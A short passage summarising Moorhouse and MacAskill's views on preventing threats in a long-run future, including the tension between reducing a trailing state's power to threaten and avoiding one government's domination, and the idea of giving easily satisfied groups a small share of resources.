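Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice. They are unsure whether the law could do this, because existing laws against blackmail and extortion do not prohibit every threat of this kind. They also say they have not studied the subject closely. Little has been published on it, partly because writing about threats may make them more likely.

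The same essay treats concentrated power as a major obstacle to a good future, since a small group in control may not include anyone with the right values. This worry can conflict with the worry about threats. If a trailing state's power to do damage is all that prevents one government from deciding everything, removing that power would make threats rarer but domination easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill also recommend giving a small share of resources to groups whose values are easy to satisfy, since this would use very little on a cosmic scale. A trailing state that mainly wanted security and a comfortable life for its people might be such a group, and the leading state could give it that share without waiting for a threat.
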